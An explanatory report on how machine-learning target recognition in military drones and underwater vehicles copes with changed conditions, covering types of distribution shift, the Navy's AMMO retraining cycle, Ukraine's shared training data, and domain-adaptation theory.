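# Adapting autonomous systems to new battlefield conditions: transfer learning, learning from few examples, and learning while deployed

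## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn under changed conditions?

An autonomous system is a machine whose software lets it act with little or no human supervision. Armed forces use such systems to navigate, to scout and to find vehicles or people in camera images, a task called automatic target recognition. Most rely on machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. These models work best in conditions that resemble their examples. When the season or the enemy's equipment changes, a model usually needs adjusting, and the people who depend on it need a way to tell whether the adjustment worked.

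A deployed system can be adapted through field retraining or on-board learning. In field retraining, people collect new data, retrain the model off the vehicle, test it and redeploy it. In on-board learning, the system changes its own parameters or stored memory while it is operating, often leaving no chance for anyone to examine the changes before relying on them.

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone carries a vehicle detector, a model that draws a box around each vehicle in an image and marks it as military or civilian. Developers trained the detector on pictures of summer farmland. The army now sends the drone to a snow-covered front, where its operators have 20 labelled images of vehicles in snow. The conditions the model was trained in (farmland) are the source environment, and the conditions it must now work in (the snowy front) are the target environment.

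### How a model learns, and what its accuracy figure covers

A label is the correct answer that a person has attached to an image, in this case the boxes and the word for each box. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a news report from June 2026, that the algorithm works out for itself how colours, patterns and textures go with labels. It does so through its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers that determine which output follows from which pixels. Training software passes images through the model, compares the output with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Written out, training looks for the model $f$ that makes this average small:

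$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of training images and $l$ the loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk. What a user cares about is the risk itself, the expected loss over everything the same source of data could produce:

$$E_{p(x,y)}[\,l(f(x),y)\,]$$

The distribution, written $p(x,y)$, describes how often each combination of image and label occurs. Developers cannot compute the risk directly because they don't have all the data, so they keep some labelled images out of training and measure accuracy on those. This gives a fair estimate of the risk as long as the images the model processes in use come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. If the detector finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in held-back pictures of summer farmland, that rate does not measure how well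 it finds vehicles in snow.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, testing and operating data all share one distribution. Safety engineers limit the harm this assumption can cause by defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as the heaviest rain or the strongest wind. Any claim that the system is safe holds only inside that domain. In a complex environment, it is hard to tell when a system has left its domain, so engineers use out-of-distribution detectors, programs that flag unfamiliar inputs, to help. The assumption is even less reliable in war. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected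 to perform in conflict as they did in testing, and that some failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, which matters in practice because each requires different new data.

In covariate shift, the distribution of input images $p(x)$ changes, while $p(y \mid x)$, the chance that a given image deserves a given label, stays the same. A simple military example is snow replacing grass, since a tank should still be labelled a tank when it is covered in snow. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including night operation, blurred cameras and a move to a new region. The correct labelling rule stays the same in all these cases, but training fitted the model to that rule only where it had examples.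 Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues filmed cars from a drone in northern Sweden for *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (2023). They point out that snow hides many of the visual features that detectors depend on, and that most detectors learn from pictures taken in normal weather. Their drone flew at 120 to 250 metres, where one pixel covered roughly 11 to 22 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a 4.5-metre car is some 20 to 40 pixels long, and snow on the roof and bonnet hides a good part of the little detail available.

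In label shift, the share of each class, $p(y)$, changes, but the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. Suppose the drone's detector correctly marks 90% of military vehicles as military and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones the same way. In an emptied combat zone where half the vehicles are military, about 95% of its "military" reports are right. If the drone moves to a road that still carries civilian traffic, where one vehicle in twenty is military, only about 49% are right, although the detector's error rates have not changed. An operator who learned to trust these reports in the combat zone would be misled by about half of them on the road. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift, for instance a vehicle type for which the detector has no name.

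In concept shift, the correct label for an image changes although the images themselves do not, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. Suppose the enemy begins to fire rockets from a common cargo truck with a closed cover. The correct label for the same pixels changes from "transport" to "launcher". Unlabelled video cannot reveal this because the trucks look the same as before, so the information has to come from another source, such as an intelligence report or somebody who saw the truck fire. The old training set also becomes wrong, since it still labels every such truck as transport. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, concept shift is the hardest of the three to repair, and after an abrupt change in the task there is little hope of doing much better than collecting new labels and training from scratch. When meanings drift slowly, a few update steps from the existing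 parameters can be enough.

A real move to a new front may well bring all three changes at once. The 20 snow images help most directly with the first. They are far too few to measure the new mix of traffic, and they help with the third only if whoever labelled them already knew about the launchers.

### Starting from an existing model

Twenty images are too few to train a detector from scratch, so developers start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and train it further on a smaller, more specific one. This is called fine-tuning. It is a form of transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned in one task or environment to learn another with less data. Developers hope that edges, wheels and shadows look similar enough everywhere that the model has to relearn only the last part of the task. Few-shot learning is the extreme case, in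 which a model must learn a new class or task from a handful of labelled examples.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors trained only on civilian data work for military use. They took eight families of publicly available detectors, most of them pretrained on 328,000 everyday photographs with labels such as car, apple and clock. They tested each one before and after fine-tuning it on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs. The test set, which none of the models had trained on, was 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks, filmed in France and Norway and partly in snow.

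Fine-tuning on the drone pictures improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. One mid-sized model's precision score, out of 100, rose from 17.5 to 27.1 in aerial views and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 in ground views. Viewpoint may not be the only cause, because every aerial frame came from France and every ground frame from Norway, so its effect can't be separated from those of place and weather. Some low scores also came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which might not matter much to an operator. Still, fine-tuning can evidently weaken one ability while improving another, and the team concluded that training on military images is "still crucial".

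The drone with 20 snow images has very little data to learn from. Mokayed and colleagues trained detectors on their Swedish footage using 4,844 frames that contained 14,985 labelled cars.

### Ways to adapt, from days to fractions of a second

The available methods differ in speed by a factor of a million or so. As they get faster, people drop out of the loop.

| Method | Time | Who or what supplies the feedback | Who can check the result |
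|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain and redeploy | Days | People who label new images, often far from the front | Testers, before the new version goes out |
| Fine-tune near the front | Hours | Operators or technicians who label a few local images | The same small team, with short tests |
| Test-time adaptation | Seconds | The unlabelled images and the model's own outputs | Nobody beforehand; an operator may notice errors later |
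| Adaptive control | Fractions of a second | Motion sensors | Engineers beforehand, by setting limits; the sensors during motion |

Retraining over days is the method with the most military backing. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, cut the time needed to update models on underwater vehicles from six months to a few days. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues propose that the Australian forces be able to produce, validate and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours, but they report that Australia has neither the teams nor the approval process for it. They focus on changes between engagements because they consider adaptation during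 contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology.

The computing for fine-tuning can plausibly be done in hours. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes several computers training a shared detector for drones. Each computer used its own images and exchanged only model parameters with a server, which keeps raw images off the network. Training took 2 hours, or 3 hours 20 minutes over a link with restricted bandwidth. These times don't include flying the mission, labelling the images or testing the result. With 20 labelled images, it is also hard to decide how many to train on and how many to hold back for testing.

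Fine-tuning can also happen on board the vehicle if the situation provides the correct answers. In *Training on the Fly* (2024), a very small drone learned to estimate where a person was standing relative to it. The person first took up a known position, for example one metre in front of the camera, and then stood still while the drone moved about and collected frames. The known starting position made human labelling unnecessary, and 32 frames were enough to improve performance by up to 39%. This method requires a cooperative subject, so it could not be used in the same way on an enemy truck.

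Without labels or a cooperating subject, a system has only the incoming images to learn from. Adjusting a model with this unlabelled data is called test-time adaptation. One common technique re-estimates the averages the model uses to normalise its internal signals, so that those signals stay in their usual range even when the scene is glaring white. This addresses changed inputs but provides no independent check on whether the model's answers have improved. A technique that treats the model's confident outputs as correct can also reinforce confident mistakes.

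Adaptive control adjusts how a system moves. An ordinary feedback controller, such as the one that keeps a coffee boiler at a set temperature, responds to errors with fixed settings. An adaptive controller also corrects those settings, using the measured difference between intended and actual motion. If ice on the propellers reduces the drone's lift, the drone sinks below its set height, its sensors detect the difference, and the controller raises its estimate of the thrust needed. This feedback arrives many times a second without anyone labeling data, whereas a detector that misses a truck gets no comparable signal.

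### What sets the battlefield apart

When delivery robots and self-driving cars encounter snow, their developers can usually send out more vehicles, gather more data and pay people to label it. West and colleagues describe operational military data, by contrast, as "sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial", and add that classification rules and poor connections often keep it from people who could use it to retrain a model. The labelled images that do reach them may be less varied than their number suggests, because twenty frames from one flight over one road are closer to one example of winter than to twenty.

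Images have to come back from the front and new parameters have to go out over weak communications links, possibly under jamming. The computers on board are also small. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that machine learning is easier to put on drones for specific, predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory. A small computer may be able to run a detector but not retrain it, because training has to store intermediate results and compute a correction for each parameter it changes.

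The largest difference is that an opponent changes the conditions on purpose. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. This is a covariate shift, because the trucks look different but should still be classified as trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of such vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint again. A truck with a different, swirling pattern had already appeared. De Cubber also expected the stripes to worsen the performance of any detector that had not been trained on them. Both men were giving expert opinions, and neither cited a field test.

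Making the detector less selective is not an easy solution. De Cubber observed that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses, and the Ukrainian strikes take place on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that a strategy that works in a stationary environment may stop working in one that can adapt. Retraining the detector doesn't change how snow looks, but it may lead the other side to repaint its trucks. How long an update stays useful then depends on how quickly the other side notices that its old paint has stopped working.

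## What happens to military systems when conditions change, and how are they updated today?

Target-recognition software had trouble with changing conditions well before machine learning. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, the recognition algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s improved somewhat but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. This reinforced a belief that only human analysts could reliably interpret a complex scene. Machine-learning models can do much more, but the few public figures on their performance in new conditions suggest that the weakness remains. Most of these figures are several years old, and none has enough detail for an outsider to check it.

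### Failures on the public record

The best-known figures concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to find military objects in drone video and satellite images. In 2024, Maven's algorithms could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). If both numbers come from similar tests, snow halved the share of tanks the system identified.

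The original report is a 2024 Bloomberg article. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of it by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 60% as a success rate for objects in general, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and that the success rate dropped in other environments. A snowfield looks very little like a desert. People had labelled at least four million images for the programme by then, which suggests that a large training set offers little protection against conditions it barely covers. Neither account gives the number of tanks in the test or how often the system mistook something else for a tank.

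In December 2017, Maven's software began labelling people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone over the Middle East. Defense One (2017) reported that it was right about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trial, after a handful of software updates. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from retraining, other fixes or easier video in the second week. The 60% figure from 2017 can't be compared with the 60% figure from 2024, because the earlier trial covered everyday objects filmed by one type of drone.

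The US Air Force had a worse result with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) relays the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program at first performed well on images from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence stayed at 90%.

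Simpson considered the confidence more worrying than the accuracy. Users tend to read a classifier's confidence score as the chance that its answer is right. On that reading, about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 90% should have been right, but in this test only about 25 were. An operator who double-checked only the answers that scored below 80% could have missed most of the errors. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from this test which change caused the errors. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told the outlet that this kind of brittleness appears when a training set has too much data from one vantage point and not enough from others. The armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but little of any other kind, and Russian missiles are harder to photograph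 from every side than pedestrians are.

Some errors after a change come from outdated records rather than faulty recognition. In 2026, US forces accidentally struck a girls' school in Iran. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. A better image classifier might not have helped, because the record of the building's use was out of date. This resembles the concept shift of the cargo truck that becomes a rocket launcher. In both cases, somebody has to learn of the change and correct the label.

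Evidence from Ukraine is more recent, but most of it consists of statements by drone makers. In combat footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, as the Institute for the Study of War recounted in June 2025. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that the drones had trouble following moving targets. The cameras on first-person-view drones, which are small, cheap and flown through a video headset, could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

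CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic. Based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, the Washington think tank reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. Both accounts could be right, since cameras differ a great deal between drones. But these figures don't measure accuracy, and a drone that locks onto something 1 kilometre away may still have locked onto the wrong thing. The paper's most striking figure, a rise in successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, is about autonomous navigation, which lets a drone reach its target without constant manual control or a stable signal, and shouldn't be read as a recognition rate either.

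CSIS credits recognition software with countering camouflage, but elsewhere lists camouflaged targets among the problems that have slowed deployment. In March 2026, Air Force Times quoted Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, as saying that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Pilots still flew most of the drones in the war as of June 2026, according to *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). None of these accounts gives rates of correct recognition before and after a change in conditions, so they support the claim that the problem persists but not any estimate of its size.

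### A retraining cycle, step by step

Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations, is the best-documented case of field retraining. It began in 2022 with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The US Navy searches the seabed for mines with unmanned underwater vehicles, which carry side-scan sonar and a recognition model. The sonar sends sound pulses out to both sides and builds a picture from the echoes, and the model picks out objects that might be mines. A defence official quoted by Bloomberg in 2024 said the models need updating because the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. A model has to tell mines from the background, which is easier on smooth sand than among rocks or debris.

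The cycle begins when someone notices that a model no longer fits its surroundings. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a vendor's account, describes software that tracks how incoming sensor data differs from the training data. It also helps to explain individual errors, such as sonar images of sunken planes that the model took for ships. Comparing new data with training data requires no labels, because software can measure, for example, how much rougher the new seabed looks than the old one. But without labels the comparison can only warn of a possible problem, because it cannot measure the model's accuracy. The model may cope well with an unusual seabed or miss a new mine on a familiar one.

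The Navy then needs recordings of the new conditions. These should include long stretches of seabed without mines, since the model also has to learn what to ignore. Radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so a vehicle usually has to surface or return before anyone can use its recordings.

Labelling comes next, and it is easy to get wrong. Sailors used to go through the underwater footage themselves to tell fish traps from explosives. According to Bloomberg, models now do most of this work, and sailors review the images sent to them. The sailors' judgments could also serve as labels for the next training run, but if the model selects the images, they won't see the mines it missed. Retraining on these judgments alone would reduce false alarms but give the model no examples of those mines. To find them, people also have to label a sample of the footage in which the model detected nothing.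 Some labels will remain guesses until a diver or a camera has inspected the object.

Developers then fine-tune the model on the new images, usually together with some of the old ones. In AMMO, Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the recognition models. According to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, five software companies supplied the supporting tools. These tools modify models, track their versions and performance, and send them back to the vehicles.

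The trained model may be too large or too slow for the computer on board, so engineers compress it. A common method is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. With a step size of 0.01, for example, engineers divide a parameter of 0.4137 by 0.01, round the result to 41, and store that whole number, which the on-board computer reads as 0.41. A detector with 10 million parameters takes up 40 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per parameter and 10 megabytes at 8 bits. It also runs faster on chips built for small whole numbers. Each rounding error is tiny, but millions of them together can change the model's output for an object it could barely recognise before compression. Faint and half-buried mines are likely to be among these objects.

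Testers should therefore test the compressed model on the same type of chip that the vehicle carries. They need images of the new seabed that weren't used in training, as well as the old test images, to check that a model that has learned to find mines among rocks can still find them on sand. The number of tests needed depends on how rare an error they want to rule out. A change to a weapon's software may also need legal approval.

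The last step is to install the new version on the vehicles. Before AMMO, this meant taking them out of the water. The Navy can now send a model remotely when a vehicle surfaces, according to Bloomberg. Ideally, the vehicle also keeps the previous version so its operators can restore it if the update performs badly.

### What "months to days" measures

The Navy tested the full update cycle in an exercise in the autumn of 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager quoted by Edwards, said that participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that the tools cut update time by 97% in the exercise. This is the same claim as "from six months to a few days", because 3% of six months is about five and a half days. Later accounts give different numbers.

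| Account | What was timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, on the 2023 exercise | Updating models on the vehicles | Not given | 97% less |
| Bloomberg, 2024, quoting an official | Deploying a model | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Same case study | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks |
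| Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Same article | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |

Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company, is the project's main contractor. Its two accounts may describe different stages of the work, and it is unclear whether the six days of retraining and the six days of deployment overlap or add up to twelve. The accounts also do not specify whether the six days are counted from when a vehicle records the first unfamiliar object, when labelled images are ready, or when a finished model is ready to deploy. The starting point matters for a crew facing a new mine, because finding and labelling enough examples of it could take longer than the rest of the process.

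Much of the saving seems to have come from removing delays rather than from faster learning. Domino explains that the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so an improved model had to wait for the vehicle's next service. The project separated the two schedules. This is a real gain that other programmes could probably copy, but it is little evidence of how well a model adapts to a new seabed.

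Officials from the Defense Innovation Unit gave the time-saving figure to the press in 2024, but they were describing their own project, and the vendors that repeat the figure sell the tools. Stone (2026) reported the figure for Reuters in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* and attributed the cut to Domino. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

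Public accounts describe accuracy only in general terms. Domino Data Lab advertises "more accurate" intelligence, and Latent AI, another vendor, cites improved confidence among sailors. Neither gives a detection rate (the share of mines the model finds) or a false-alarm rate from before and after an update. Defence officials told Bloomberg that the technology halved the time needed to search the seabed, shortened missions by two days and freed ten sailors. These results are useful, but a model that flags fewer objects shortens a search even if it misses some mines.

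The project drew wider attention in 2026 because of Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. In late April the Navy awarded Domino a contract that press reports valued at up to $100 million. According to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), the firm part is $16.6 million for one year, and the total reaches $99.7 million only if the Navy takes up all four one-year extensions, which would run until April 2031. The notice covers machine learning for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines or Hormuz. That connection comes from Stone's report, which quotes Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson. He said that if underwater vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to hunt Iranian mines in the strait, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year."

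Robinson was describing what the software could do, not reporting a deployment. The move would be demanding because the seabed and the mines would both change at once. Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported in September that Navy divers and underwater drones had later cleared mines from the strait. A successful clearance doesn't show how many of the mines a retrained model found, or how many it would have missed without the divers. The programme is already expanding beyond mines. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that an earlier award had widened its scope.

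### Small models and pooled data in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies need to update very large numbers of cheap drones that may fly only once. CSIS found that the companies train small models on small datasets instead of building one large model for everything. Small models run on inexpensive chips and take less time to retrain. Many firms start from freely available vision models, and some sell the result as a module that fits several kinds of drone. The module contains a compact chip, software and sometimes a camera. Like AMMO, it separates the software from the vehicle, so a firm can improve its recognition model without redesigning the drone.

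The approach works because each model has a narrow task. A model that only has to find armoured vehicles at a few hundred metres in one region and season needs far fewer examples than one that must work everywhere. However, its training data covers a narrow range of conditions, and the battlefield can quickly change beyond that range. Frequent updates make up for this as long as new data keeps arriving, so CSIS concludes that recognition models need a continuous supply of battlefield data as the enemy changes its methods of evasion. The approach was still a small part of the war effort when CSIS studied it. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

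Companies get their data from their own combat operations, social media and the Ministry of Defence. The ministry can select relevant parts of its larger collection and let companies train models on them in a protected environment. Much of the official data is a by-product of fighting. Drones and cameras feed a battle-management system called Delta, and an attached application named Vezha streams and analyses the video. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Vezha uses recognition software called Avengers to find targets. Footage that helps a unit aim its artillery can also become training material once someone labels it.

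In September 2026 Ukraine opened its training platform, Avengers AI Labs, to British firms. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a collection of more than 5 million labelled frames, built mainly from Delta, that covers tanks, artillery, infantry, Shahed attack drones and other targets. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but had not given another country access to a platform for training models on it. Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. They must work inside a secure environment and cannot download the data.

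Five million frames is far more than most military developers have, but the count overstates the variety of the footage. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would make up only about 56 hours of video. The labellers presumably skipped most near-identical frames, but the range of places, seasons and vehicles still matters more than the number of frames. The Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people who are still fighting, which makes the data less useful for tracking recent changes. A British firm can learn from it what a tank looks like in mud, snow or smoke. But if Russian crews repainted their trucks last week, a Ukrainian unit with its own fresh footage could react before the firm had seen an example.

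Russia had no comparable system as of June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russian progress would depend in part on building one. Its closest announced project was the "Digital Sky of Russia", a draft concept from the state satellite-navigation and technology organisations. It would join satellite and drone data in a single network operated by people and AI, and its planners meant to submit the proposal to ministries by mid-July 2025. Even with that network, someone would still have to label the footage and run the training. The institute also said that the Kremlin was centralising drone development and had prevented some of the volunteer groups that pioneered much of it from visiting the front. If so, Russia may have been cutting off some of the developers best placed to notice when a model stopped working.

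### Training without moving the footage

Pooling footage in one place takes bandwidth, and it creates a target for spies. Federated training, the method described earlier in which computers share parameters but not images, avoids both problems in part. After each round of training, the server averages the parameters that the units have sent in and returns the result to them:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

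Here $w_k$ stands for the parameters from unit $k$, $n_k$ for the number of images that unit trained on, and $n$ for the total across all $K$ units. A unit with more images has more influence on the shared model.

This weighting suits a force whose units all face similar conditions, but it works badly for the reconnaissance drone with 20 snow images. If the other units hold 4,980 images of summer farmland, the snow unit's parameters get 0.4% of the weight in each average, and the shared model will hardly learn about snow. The server could give rare conditions more weight, though 20 images would then have an outsized effect on every unit's detector. Alternatively, the snow unit could fine-tune its own copy of the shared model, which would leave the other units unaffected.

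The bandwidth saved also depends on the model's size and the number of training rounds. A 40-megabyte model is much smaller than hours of video, but sending it out and back a hundred times uses 8 gigabytes per unit. Each unit still needs someone to label its footage, and labelers are often the scarcest resource near a front. An attacker who intercepts the parameters can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training images. Ukraine's platform for British firms instead solves the secrecy problem by keeping the footage in one protected place and having developers work with it there.

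## What does theory guarantee when a model is moved to a new environment?

Anyone who retrains a mine-hunting model for a new seabed assumes that part of what it learned on the old one still applies. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well trained models can perform on new data, makes this assumption precise. Its best-known result for a change of environment gives an upper limit on the model's error in the new environment, but that limit includes a quantity that nobody can measure without labels from the new environment.

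### A ceiling on the error

The theory is simplest for yes-or-no questions, so suppose the reconnaissance drone's model only has to decide whether the vehicle in an image is military. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that the model's error in the target environment is at most a sum of three numbers:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

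Here $h$ is the model, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its source error, the share of farmland images it gets wrong. Developers can estimate this from images held back from training.

The distance $d$ compares the images of the two environments, $D_S$ and $D_T$, without their labels. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all models that training could have produced, such as every possible setting of one network's parameters. Any two of these models disagree about some share of the farmland images and some share of the snow images. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of models. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 10% of farmland images and 40% of snow images, the distance is 0.60. In practice, researchers approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better it separates them, the larger the estimate.

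The last term, $\lambda$, is the shared error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is small if one network could recognise military vehicles on both grass and snow, even if nobody has found its parameters yet.

The proof compares $h$ with the best shared model, $h^*$. Whenever $h$ gets a snow image wrong, either $h^*$ gets it wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on snow. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on farmland by at most half the distance. On farmland, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds, the target error of $h$ is at most its source error plus half the distance plus $\lambda$, which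 is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$.

Suppose the source error is 0.05, half the distance is 0.30 and the shared error is 0.04. The target error is then at most 0.39, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. A commander could do little with this guarantee, because it holds for a model that is wrong on 5% of snow images as well as for one that is wrong on 39%.

The guarantee is often weaker in real cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on a program that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. When they trained it on reviews of books or DVDs and applied it to reviews of clothing, the distance term alone was well above one half. A modern network could probably tell summer farmland from snow almost perfectly, which would push half the distance close to 1 and leave no guarantee. A full calculation also adds a correction for measuring the distance on a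 limited sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each environment, that correction is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. The team left it out and relied on the shape of the bound instead of its values. The shape was informative, since more distant sources did lead to more errors.

Nobody can compute the shared error without target labels, because it includes the target error of $h^*$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a team with enough target data to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a source model. For the reviews, they assumed that the shared error was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. Expecting a detector trained on farmland to work in snow requires a similar assumption, that the features that identify vehicles are much the same in both.

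### Two worlds that look the same

No method, however clever, can make up for the missing labels. The covered cargo trucks at the snowy front could all be carrying supplies or all be hiding rocket launchers, and the video and the farmland training set would be the same either way.

A method that uses no target labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it produces the same model. For each truck, that model's prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. If it gets 10% of the trucks wrong in the first world, it gets 90% wrong in the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Extra unlabeled video doesn't help, because it would also be identical in both worlds.

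Even if the worlds differ on only 20% of the vehicles, the same reasoning gives an error rate of at least 10% in one of them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this argument formally. The proofs apply to any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much it has of either. The paper also tests whether three common assumptions would exclude the bad cases: a small distance between the environments, a small shared error, and an unchanged labelling rule (the condition for covariate shift).

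| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small distance and small shared error | Yes |
| Small distance and unchanged labelling rule | No |
| Small shared error and unchanged labelling rule | No |

An unchanged labelling rule adds little, even when the two environments are hard to tell apart. The proof uses points on a line. All the source data lie at odd-numbered positions and have the label "civilian", while all the target data lie at even-numbered positions and have the label "military". The points alternate so closely that simple models can hardly separate the two environments, so the distance between them is small. No point changes its label, because no point occurs in both environments. Yet a model trained on the source data is wrong about nearly all the target data. A drone likewise almost never records exactly the same pixels twice, so it is nearly always true that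 identical pictures have the same label, but this doesn't help a model label a new picture. Developers need the stronger assumption that a single model can fit both the old pictures and the new ones.

The theorems also cast doubt on reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight in training to the source images most like the target. Suppose each image is represented by a number between 0 and 1, and the only available models are cut-offs that mark everything below some value as military and everything above it as civilian. The source images are spread evenly over this range, and all are military except those between 0.85 and 0.95. All the target images lie above 0.95. Ordinary training chooses a cut-off of 0.85, which misclassifies only the top 5% of source images, and so it marks every target image as civilian. Reweighting concentrates on that top 5%, which are military, and so it marks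 every target image as military. This cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the target vehicles are military but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are civilian, and the data available to the developers are the same in both cases.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may only want to know how accurate the current model is at the new front. That is just as hard as finding a better one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, proves that source data and unlabelled target data, combined with an assumption about the shift, determine a model's target accuracy only if they also determine how likely each label is for each target image. Those probabilities would be enough to work out the best possible model.

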